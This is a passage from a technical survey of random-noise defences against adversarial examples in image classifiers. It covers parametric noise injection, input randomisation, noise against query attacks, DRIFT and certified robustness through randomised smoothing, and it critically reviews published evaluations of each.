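A larger limitation is that random noise rarely pushes the input in the direction an attacker would choose. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, all with the same weight w. An l-infinity attack of size s moves every input in the harmful direction and shifts the score by 3,072·w·s. Independent noise with standard deviation s pushes some inputs up and others down. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the score is √3,072·w·s. The attack therefore moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as one standard deviation of the noise.

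Equal weights give the largest ratio, but weights drawn from a normal distribution still give about 44. Even with noise as strong as RSE's 0.2, an attack of 8/255 on equal weights shifts the score by nearly nine standard deviations of the noise's effect on the score, which the network would practically never meet in training.

Curvature widens the gap. Suppose one eigenvalue of H is 100 and the other 3,071 are zero. Noise raises the loss by 50σ² on average. An attacker who moves σ√3,072, the typical length of the noise, along the one curved direction raises the loss 3,072 times as much. CURE and LLR avoid this weakness by choosing their directions. The gap is also consistent with the low robust accuracy of the network that Chan and colleagues trained with random noise alone.

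### Parametric Noise Injection

RSE's designers chose its noise levels by hand. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose them. Each value v in a layer becomes

v + α · η

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's own values, and α is a learned scale that starts at 0.25. The noise can go on the input, on the activations or on the weights. By default it goes on the weights, with one α per layer.

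Ordinary training almost eliminates this noise. Rakin and colleagues found that every α shrank to 0.009 or less, and accuracy under PGD was 0.00%. The trace formula predicts this shrinkage, because less noise lowers the loss wherever the trace is positive.

They therefore combined PNI with adversarial training, weighting the losses on clean and attacked images equally. Several of the first layers now kept substantial noise, with an α of up to 0.77, while most later layers still had almost none. The combination worked only when the noise was also on during the training attack. When it was off, one α grew to 5.9, the others stayed near zero, and accuracy under PGD was 18.11%.

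That condition suggests a less welcome explanation, that the noise may survive because it weakens the training attack. The attack uses a single random draw for each gradient, so noise that spoils its gradients also lowers the training loss. Similarly, a network can learn to defeat FGSM during catastrophic overfitting.

The results on CIFAR-10 looked good. With a 20-layer residual network, PNI had 84.89% clean accuracy and 45.94% under seven-step PGD at 8/255, against 83.84% and 39.14% for adversarial training alone. Rakin and colleagues also switched the noise off in the trained networks and attacked them again. Accuracy under PGD, in per cent, was:

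| Network | Adversarial training | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1 | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1 | 43.5 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1 | 49.1 | 43.8 |

Rakin and colleagues trained seven networks with PNI, and when the noise was removed, six were less robust than networks given plain adversarial training. Except perhaps in the deepest network, the whole gain came from randomness during the attack and not from more robust weights. Rakin and colleagues deny that this is gradient masking. On a larger network, accuracy stopped falling at about 40 PGD steps and was still higher than that of adversarial training at 100. They argue that more steps would eventually have broken the defence if noisy gradients were the explanation.

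Results against other attacks were mixed. The C&W attack needed an average change of length 1.97 on the wide ResNet-20 with or without PNI. On an 18-layer network, PNI raised the length from 2.39 to 2.63. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from the outputs succeeded on 57.72% of 200 images against PNI, compared with nearly 80% against adversarial training, but random outputs hamper such estimates too.

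### Averaging the gradient

These tests omit the averaged-gradient attack, also called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker computes the gradient n times with fresh noise and follows the mean. Each gradient is the gradient of the average loss plus a random error. Averaging n independent draws divides the variance of the error by n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws. The noise increases the computation the attacker needs, but the attacker can still find the direction that raises the average loss.

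Taking more PGD steps is a poor substitute for using more noise draws per step. Suppose that the true gradient for some pixel is 0.1 and the noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, and with one draw that sign is right 54% of the time. Suppose also that the budget allows three steps in each direction and PGD clips the pixel at the edge. After many steps, the pixel is on average only about a fifth of the way to the edge that raises the loss, and further steps don't change that average.

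| Draws averaged per step | Sign correct | Average position after many steps, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 21% |
| 20 | 67% | 70% |
| 100 | 84% | 92% |
| 400 | 98% | 99% |

A single-draw attack on a noisy network would produce a plateau after 40 steps, so the plateau doesn't rule out gradient masking in PNI.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made averaging the standard test for random defences in 2018, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They circumvented several defences, including stochastic activation pruning, which randomly removes some of a network's activations on every pass. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the network with one set of activations missing, but the next pass will lack a different set. The weights stay the same, however, so averaging gradients over many passes recovers a direction that works against most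 sets. Liu and colleagues, whose own method is closely related, list pruning among the defences that white-box attacks can bring to nearly zero accuracy.

With 20 draws per step and 100 steps, the attack takes 2,000 gradient computations per image instead of 100. RSE also requires more computation from the defender, since it needs ten or more passes for every image it classifies, attacked or not.

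### Independent tests

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested both methods against PGD with gradients averaged over several noise draws. Averaging over ten draws cut RSE's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had little additional effect. They concluded that RSE masks gradients, but that averaging alone does not defeat RSE.

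They also point out a flaw in comparisons at equal c, such as those in Liu and colleagues' table, because the same c leads to different distortion on different networks. At c = 0.4, for example, the C&W attack changed images by 0.63 on average for RSE and by 0.57 for adversarial training. At equal distortion, RSE did better than adversarial training under C&W and worse under PGD. PNI did about as well as adversarial training under C&W at most distortions. Adding RSE's noise to adversarial training gave the best results in most cases, which is the strongest independent evidence that noise adds robustness beyond what adversarial training provides.

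Rakin and colleagues got their best result with noise on the weights (45.94%, against 43.25% to 43.83% with noise on the input or activations alone), but Dziedzic and Krishnan found noise on the activations much more effective. They reason that activations vary more than weights and so tolerate stronger noise. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights of a trained network, its accuracy fell to chance. These findings may not conflict, because all the networks in the PNI experiments were adversarially trained and used learned noise levels, most of them tiny.

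Black-box attacks are not a reliable check for masking in noisy networks. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried the Boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Noise shifts this boundary between forward passes, so only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the attack began to move them. The attack failed against RSE even after they fixed this problem.

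Croce and Hein had to adjust AutoAttack for the same reason. They left out FAB, whose results lie so close to the boundary that a little noise undoes them, and averaged the effect of each Square Attack change over 20 passes. One defence they tested was an adversarially trained ensemble of residual networks with injected noise, by Wang and colleagues (2019), which had a reported accuracy of 51.48% at 8/255. Auto-PGD with 20 averaged gradients lowered this to 48.81%, and the full set of attacks lowered it to 45.56%.

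A loss of 5.9 points is moderate, and the ensemble is still 1.5 points above Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. However, the two differ in architecture, and Croce and Hein did not test the ensemble without noise. Most of the remaining robustness probably comes from adversarial training, because several other random defences in the same test lacked anything comparable and lost 20 points or more.

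### Successors to PNI, and a smoother attack

The later *Learn2Perturb* (2020) notes that PNI's noise tends towards zero as training goes on. To counter this, it alternates between training the network and training the noise, with many separate noise levels in each layer instead of one. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) allows noise to be correlated across features, so that it can be stronger in some directions than in others.

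Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) retrained and attacked these methods in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*. They had designed weight-covariance alignment themselves, so their test of that method is not independent, though they had no motive to make it look bad. They argue that averaging over the network's noise gives a good gradient at one point but does not help if the loss surface around that point is rough. Their attack therefore also averages over nearby images, which it makes by adding Gaussian noise of 0.05. Each step uses 16 nearby images and 16 draws of the network's noise for each image, which requires 256 gradients.

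The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer residual network, with attacks of ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. SE-SNN is a simpler method that adds noise only in the second-to-last layer.

| Defence | Plain PGD | 16 noise draws | 16 nearby images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-SNN | 46.6 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| PNI | 50.6 | 49.1 | 48.7 | 34.8 |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9 | 54.4 | 55.0 | 47.2 |
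| Weight-covariance alignment | 72.0 | 58.4 | 61.1 | 53.3 |

Averaging over 16 draws alone barely weakened PNI, which seems to support its designers' claims. The combined attack removed another 14 points, and with 100 steps it left PNI at 13.7%, Learn2Perturb at 18.2% and weight-covariance alignment at 37.6%. An evaluation that only averaged over 16 draws would have overstated the robustness of all four defences.

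Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that smoothing does something that more noise draws cannot, but their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They tried each kind of averaging alone with up to 32 samples, but the combination uses 256, and each nearby image also comes with fresh network noise. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from a more accurate mean. Smoothing does have an effect of its own, because the same attack also weakened two defences that contain no randomness.

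PNI's 13.7% is also surprisingly low. PNI includes adversarial training, and Madry and colleagues' model, which uses only adversarial training, keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. Either the noise undermined the adversarial training, for which the tests with the noise off give some evidence, or the retrained network was worse than the original. Eustratiadis and colleagues warn that their retrained models may not match the published scores exactly. Running the networks without noise would have helped to decide between these explanations, but they did not do so.

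### Noise shaped like an attack

If random noise is weak because it seldom points in a harmful direction, one remedy is to make it point in harmful directions more often. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, using a method inspired by the variable responses of neurons in the brain. They run clean and attacked images through a trained network and record how the attack changes the activations of one layer. From these changes they compute a covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. They then add Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the rest on clean images.

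The main tests used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Preble and colleagues compared the full covariance with noise that varies in strength but not in correlation (diagonal) and with equal noise everywhere, and scaled all three to the same total variance. At a budget of 0.16, or about 41/255, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Equal noise | No noise |
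|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 39 | 35 | 16 |
| PGD | 35 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Auto-PGD | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Square Attack | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |

The text gives 55% for Auto-PGD at a budget of 0.166, which conflicts with the 33% in the table. The 55% fits the results that Preble and colleagues report elsewhere for a budget of 0.10, so 0.166 is probably a mistake.

Shaped noise has a large advantage, and a covariance computed from images with plain Gaussian noise worked about as well against the gradient attacks as one computed from the attack being tested. But Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over the noise, and they don't say clearly whether they attacked the noisy network or the original one. If they attacked the original, the results show only how well its adversarial examples transfer to the noisy network. If they attacked the noisy network, a single-draw attack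 would have had the weakness that averaging corrects. Shaped noise might make that weakness worse, because it is strongest in the directions in which attacks move the activations and could disturb the gradient most where an attacker needs it.

The comparison between the shapes may still hold under a better attack, but the reported accuracies are probably too high. Even with these accuracies, shaped noise did worse than adversarial training, with 57% under PGD at a budget of 0.1 compared with 74%. Preble and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and stronger noise also reduced its accuracy on clean images.

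## Noise added to the input of a finished model

A defender can also randomise only the input of a trained network at inference. This needs no training, and adding Gaussian noise takes one line of code. How much it helps depends on whether the attacker has the weights or can only query the network.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Wang and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017). Before each pass, the method enlarges the image to a random size and places it at a random position on a slightly larger blank canvas. For example, a 299-pixel image grows to between 310 and 331 pixels on a 331-pixel canvas. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method came second in the defence track of a public contest, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

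In one experiment, Xie and colleagues padded 330-pixel images to 331 pixels, which leaves only four possible positions. Images made by an iterative attack on one position transferred poorly to the other three, and they concluded that different padding patterns were an effective defence. But each attack was computed for only one position, and an attacker who averages the gradient over all four can look for a change that works on all of them.

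Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the full defence in this way, with an attack that averaged over 30 random draws at each of 1,000 steps and succeeded on every image. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues later found, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), that the averaging was unnecessary. Their attack used one draw per step and also succeeded on every image, in 200 steps. Single-draw attacks on four other random defences succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, using no more gradient computations than the original averaged attacks.

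In the earlier example of a noisy pixel, extra steps did not help because the budget had room for only three steps in each direction. If each step is a tenth as long, the errors cancel over many small moves. With the same 54% of signs correct, the pixel eventually gets 81% of the way to the harmful edge on average, instead of 21%.

Averaging over several noise draws in each step still helps the attacker when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues tested a targeted attack on ImageNet networks that added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to their inputs. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

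Some favourable results for input noise come from tests in which the attack did not account for the noise. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, compared four random defences on ImageNet, and plain input noise beat three methods that perturb the network's weights. However, they made the adversarial examples against the undefended network, so the comparison shows only how well noise disrupts attacks that were not designed to overcome it.

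### Robustness against invariance

Strong noise lowers clean accuracy, so defenders often fine-tune the network on noisy images to recover the lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this undoes the defence, because noise that does not change the network's answer cannot change the outcome of an attack.

They illustrate this with an input x that is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier answers with the sign of x. The defence adds to x a random number with mean 1 and variance σ². Without retraining, the classifier answers with the sign of the noisy input. Retraining corrects for the shift by moving the threshold from 0 to 1. A majority vote over very many noisy copies then gives the same answers as the undefended classifier.

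The table shows this calculation for σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5. The third column gives the share of correctly classified inputs that remain correctly classified under attack, which is the measure Gao and colleagues use. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive the attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
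| Noise, no retraining | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

By their measure, the noise helps at first, but the benefit shrinks as the classifier adapts. The last column shows that fewer inputs remain correctly classified overall, because the noise causes so many mistakes of its own. The classifier performs best when the vote has removed the effect of the noise entirely.

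Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 8/255. For BaRT, a defence that applies several random image transformations in a row, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, a targeted attack was almost impossible before fine-tuning and much more effective afterwards.

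Their theorem covers only this simple setting. A random defence could escape the trade-off if its randomness disrupted adversarial inputs but not clean ones, though few seem to have done so. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which broke a series of published defences, concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that does not rely on it in a principled way.

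### How small noise misleads a query attacker

An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient of the loss ℓ much as SPSA does, from the scores of two nearby images:

[ℓ(x + βu) − ℓ(x)] / β · u

Here u is a random direction with standard normal entries and β is the size of the probe. If the defender adds new noise to every query, with standard deviation σ in each pixel, the attacker compares ℓ(x + βu + η₁) with ℓ(x + η₂) instead. For a nearly straight loss, the difference divided by β is

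uᵀ∇ℓ + (η₁ − η₂)ᵀ∇ℓ / β

The first term is the signal, and its typical size is the length of the gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖. The second is the error, and its typical size is √2 · σ‖∇ℓ‖/β. The gradient's length cancels from the ratio:

error / signal = √2 · σ/β

With σ = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the error is 14 times as large as the signal because the noise is large compared with the attacker's probe. The noise is still small compared with the distance to the decision boundary, so it hardly affects the classification.

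In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added noise of 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, to CIFAR-10 images. This changed the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of the most likely other class by about 0.04. A probe a tenth as large as the noise would typically change the gap by about 0.004, which is too small to detect against the noise in a single comparison.

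The attacker can submit each image T times and average the scores, which divides the error by √T. In this example, T has to be 200 to reduce the error to the size of the signal, so one comparison takes 400 queries instead of two. A larger probe also increases the signal relative to the error, but it makes the straight-line approximation less accurate.

Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging can fail however many queries the attacker makes, because the average score of noisy images differs from the score of the clean image. For example, if the function is xᵀx and x holds the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raises the average by about 15. But the increase is the same at every x, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. More generally, the attacker has to fool the noisy classifier, so its average score is the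 right quantity to estimate.

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) also derived how the strength of the defence depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's. They fine-tune the network on images with Gaussian noise so that it loses less accuracy at a larger σ. The invariance trade-off does less harm here because, if fine-tuning flattens the loss, it shrinks both the attacker's signal and the error added by the defender's noise, and their ratio stays the same.

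### Results against query attacks

Byun and colleagues tested their defence on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. HopSkipJump, one of the attacks, uses only the predicted class and searches along the decision boundary. The attack columns show success rates on ImageNet after 20,000 queries, with changes to the input of Euclidean length up to 5. All figures are in per cent.

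| Defence | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, ImageNet | HopSkipJump | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.34 | 76.13 | 99.6 | 87.9 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 91.33 | 76.10 | 32.4 | 29.5 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 90.57 | 75.47 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | not tested | 74.26 | 16.0 | 22.5 |

Noise of 0.01 lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Noise of 0.02 lowered it by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet. The weakest noise was a less reliable defence than the ImageNet average suggests. HopSkipJump still succeeded against it on 81.9% of CIFAR-10 images after 10,000 queries, compared with 89.2% for the undefended network.

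Byun and colleagues then let HopSkipJump repeat every query and take the most frequent answer. The table shows its success rates in per cent against noise of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, by total number of queries. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Total queries | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7 | 18.2 | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 27.3 | – |
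| 100,000 | 30.1 | – | 34.9 | 34.0 |
| 200,000 | 31.0 | – | – | 46.6 |

They conclude that repeating queries makes the attack less successful for the same total number of queries, but this is true only of the smaller totals. At 200,000 queries, the attack with 20 repeats succeeds 1.5 times as often as the attack without repeats, and its success rate is still rising. Even so, the defence forces the attack to use far more queries, since HopSkipJump reached a success rate of 86.4% with 2,000 queries when there was no noise.

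Averaging ten repeats did little to help most of the other attacks, and two that use the scores still succeeded on only about 10% of ImageNet images. This is consistent with the formula, since ten repeats reduce the error only about threefold. Byun and colleagues also considered larger probes but tested only averaging.

The noise is less effective against an attacker who can take gradients from a similar network. An attack guided by two such networks succeeded on 61.2% of ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, despite noise of 0.01. Its success rate was 81.6% against adversarial training alone and 42.4% against adversarial training with noise. Much of that 42.4% consists of images that the defended network misclassifies without any attack. Excluding those images, the success rate against the combined defence was 16.4%.

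Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the hidden features of a trained network at inference instead of to the input. They use the gradient of the attacker's objective to choose which layers receive it. They report little effect on accuracy and better resistance both to attackers who see scores and to those who see only the predicted class. The noise still changes from query to query, so an attacker can also reduce its effect by averaging.

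Another option is to change the scores after the network has computed them. This preserves every prediction, whereas noise on the input can alter some (*Dashed Line Defense*, 2026). The drawback is that an attacker who uses only the predicted class sees no change.

### Attackers who try again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) object in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness gives an attacker a new chance with every submission. If the classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability p each time, it labels the image correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. An image that fools the classifier 5% of the time will therefore fool it at least once in 50 submissions with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. The attacker can do this without gradients or scores by resubmitting the same file.

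Resubmitting an image helps an attacker only if the 5% error rate applies to each submission of that image. If the classifier always gets the same 5% of images wrong, resubmitting them changes nothing. A single average accuracy does not distinguish the two cases. *DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, lists this resubmission risk among the problems in testing defences that use a diffusion model to clean the image.

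Repeated attempts are realistic where queries take little effort and carry little risk, and where one success is worth a lot. Spam filtering and intrusion detection are examples, and *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) proposed random defences for both. A spammer can send thousands of copies of a message and profit if a few get through. Randomness is better suited to a face scanner that locks after three failures, since an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt has only a 14% chance of succeeding within three attempts.

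Attackers can also resubmit inputs to learn which answers to trust. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), simulated attackers sent each probe several times and discarded those that received inconsistent answers. This raised the measured effectiveness of their attacks by 16.7%.

Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed, so that every image receives the same noise and a second attempt gets the same answer. They tested this against attackers with access to the model's weights. A classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image was about equally robust with fixed and random noise once each vote used five copies. A defence that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model had a robust accuracy of 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise. They attribute most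 of the robustness to the deterministic cleaning step. The 21-point gap between fixed and fresh noise could reflect a real gain in robustness, or the changing noise could have hindered the attack.

Defenders reply that a test should judge the classifier's average over the randomness rather than a single noisy pass. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that this average is deterministic. A fair test should therefore estimate it from enough passes before counting an attack as successful, and a deployed system can do the same. Suppose one pass gets an image wrong with probability 0.4. A vote of 101 passes is wrong about 2% of the time, so an attacker who tries 50 times still has a nearly two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,001 passes the risk practically disappears, except for images on which the vote is almost tied.

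Each remedy weakens the protection against query attacks. Averaging many passes for every answer also gives the attacker cleaner scores. Using the same noise for every query makes η₁ and η₂ equal, which removes the error term from the gradient estimate. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against query attacks, and their advice concerns attackers who have the weights. A defender who uses fresh noise to disrupt gradient estimation therefore needs another way to stop repeated submissions, such as a limit on queries.

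### DRIFT

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) argue that averaging gradients over random draws defeats random defences because those gradients point in similar directions. They train four small filters to make the gradients differ and place them in front of a finished classifier. Each pass sends the image through one filter chosen at random. The classifier's weights do not change, but the filters were trained for 100 epochs on part of ImageNet's validation set, using both clean and attacked images.

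Two terms in the training loss penalise the squared cosine of the angle between gradients. This pushes the gradients towards right angles, which weakens an averaged attack but does not stop it. If four gradients of equal length are all at right angles to one another, a step along their average raises the loss through each filter half as fast as a step designed for that filter alone. Opposing gradients would obstruct the attack more, but the squared cosine penalises them as heavily as aligned ones.

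The main adaptive tests used a budget of 4/255, 40 steps and five random draws per step. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Network | Clean | PGD, averaged | AutoAttack, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.66 | 53.78 | 50.12 |
| Inception-v3 | 80.96 | 50.40 | 49.66 |
| DeiT-S | 82.42 | 48.15 | 47.97 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.48 | 56.74 | 54.90 |

Guesmi and Shafique emphasise higher figures, such as 60.19% for ResNet-v2 under PGD, from an attack that ignores the filters when it computes gradients. The filters are differentiable, so ignoring them only weakens the attack, and the figures in the table are the relevant ones.

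Five draws are also too few. In a separate test on ViT-B/16, accuracy under averaged PGD fell from 57.62% with five draws to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with 20. At 8/255, accuracy with 20 draws was 18.47%. With four filters, five random draws miss at least one filter about three quarters of the time. An attacker who knows the filters can instead get the exact average by taking one gradient through each of the four.

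Guesmi and Shafique also checked for gradient masking by comparing computed slopes with measured changes in the loss along random directions. The typical disagreement was 0.005 to 0.008, which they consider small. But with a median gradient length of 1.67 in 150,528 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is only about 0.004. The disagreement is at least as large as the slope, so the check does not show that the gradients were reliable.

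The comparison with adversarial training is also weak. The adversarially trained ResNet-v2 kept only 3.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best ImageNet model on RobustBench, which has a different architecture, keeps 59.68% at the same perturbation budget. Many of the published accuracies are exact multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of only 189 images and a standard error of almost four points.

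The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. No other team seems to have published a re-test, and RobustBench does not accept random defences.

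## Randomised smoothing: noise with a certificate

The noise defences described so far have no proof of robustness, so we can only test them by attacking them. Randomised smoothing adds the same Gaussian noise but treats the majority vote over noisy copies of the image as the classifier to defend. With infinitely many copies, the vote is a fixed function of the image, and each class's share of it can change only slowly as the image changes, which makes a guarantee possible.

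### A guarantee borrowed from privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took their argument from a theory about hiding individual records in a database. An algorithm A with random output is differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ slightly and any set S of outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

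Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, not a perturbation budget and a perturbation. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If noise makes a network's scores private in this sense, no small change to the image can alter a class's average score by much. The winning class is certain to keep its lead if its average score exceeds

e^(2ε) × (highest rival score) + (1 + e^ε) × δ

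With the paper's values of ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the winning class needs a score above about 0.56 for a certificate if its closest rival scores 0.05.

The noise can go into the image or an early layer, because later layers cannot undo the guarantee. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added it inside an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input, which they placed in front of an already trained classifier. They certified 59% of images as correctly classified under any change of Euclidean length up to 0.09. This was the first certificate on ImageNet, but a change of that length, spread evenly over a 299-pixel-wide image, alters each pixel value by less than a twentieth of one brightness step. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%.

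### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a much stronger guarantee for the same noise. Let f be any base classifier, and let the smoothed classifier g return the class that f is most likely to give for x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If the top class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

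R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal number stays below with probability p.

If σ = 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. The earlier privacy bound, as Cohen and colleagues restate it, gives only about 0.20 for the same numbers. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, a length of 0.64 corresponds to a change of 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255, per value. The guarantee allows a larger change per value when fewer values change, and it covers a change of 160/255 to any single value.

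The proof looks for the base classifier that a shift would hurt most. Suppose an analyst knows only that f returns class A for 90% of the noisy copies of x. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of copies. The share of class A falls furthest if f returns A exactly where the moved cloud is thin relative to the original one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of their densities depends only on the position along δ, so the worst possible f is a linear classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, the probability of class A is still at least

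Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this lower limit is 0.78 after a shift of 0.25, 0.61 after a shift of 0.5 and 0.50 after a shift of 0.64. At a shift of 0.64, class A may lose its majority.

Cohen and colleagues mention a later restatement, in which Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. With two classes, the radius is therefore a margin divided by a maximum slope, as in the simple Lipschitz certificate. The noise limits the slope without any constraint on the network.

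Smoothing a linear classifier does not make it more robust. In the three-input example with weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and a score of 0.34, the input is at a Euclidean distance of 0.34/0.616, or 0.55, from the boundary. Under noise with σ = 0.5, the classifier predicts the correct class with a probability of 0.865, from which the theorem gives a certified radius of 0.55. The certificate is therefore exact, but the smoothed classifier is identical to the original.

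Smoothing changes the decision function where its regions are small or strongly curved. Suppose a class occupies the interval from −0.3 to 0.3 on a line. With σ = 0.5, at most 45% of noisy copies land there, so if there are two classes, that class never wins the vote. Smoothing therefore removes narrow pockets where adversarial examples could lie, but it can also shrink legitimate regions. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites earlier work in which this shrinkage made accuracy uneven across classes.

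Cohen and colleagues also proved that the class probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because a linear classifier with the same probabilities would violate it. A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate shows. For example, they constructed a smoothed classifier that never changes its answer but whose certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

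### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification algorithm estimates it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
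4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The algorithm uses separate samples in the first two steps because reusing the samples used to choose the top class would bias the count in that class's favour. It then sets p_B to one minus the lower bound on p_A, which covers the worst case, where a single other class has all the remaining probability.

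If the candidate appears 90,000 times, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. If it appears 90 times in a sample of 100, the bound drops to about 0.78 and the radius to 0.38.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, which is 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ. Certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at a radius that depends on σ and the number of samples, however robust the network is.

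On one graphics card, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds per ImageNet image with a 50-layer one. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Smoothing therefore takes about 100 forward passes for a prediction and 100,000 for a certificate, compared with one for an undefended network.

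### Training with the same noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier classifies noisy images correctly. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Ordinary training does not include such images. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy was close to zero.

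Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each network on images with noise of the same σ they used for the vote. Certified accuracy fell when the two noise levels differed, and too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much.

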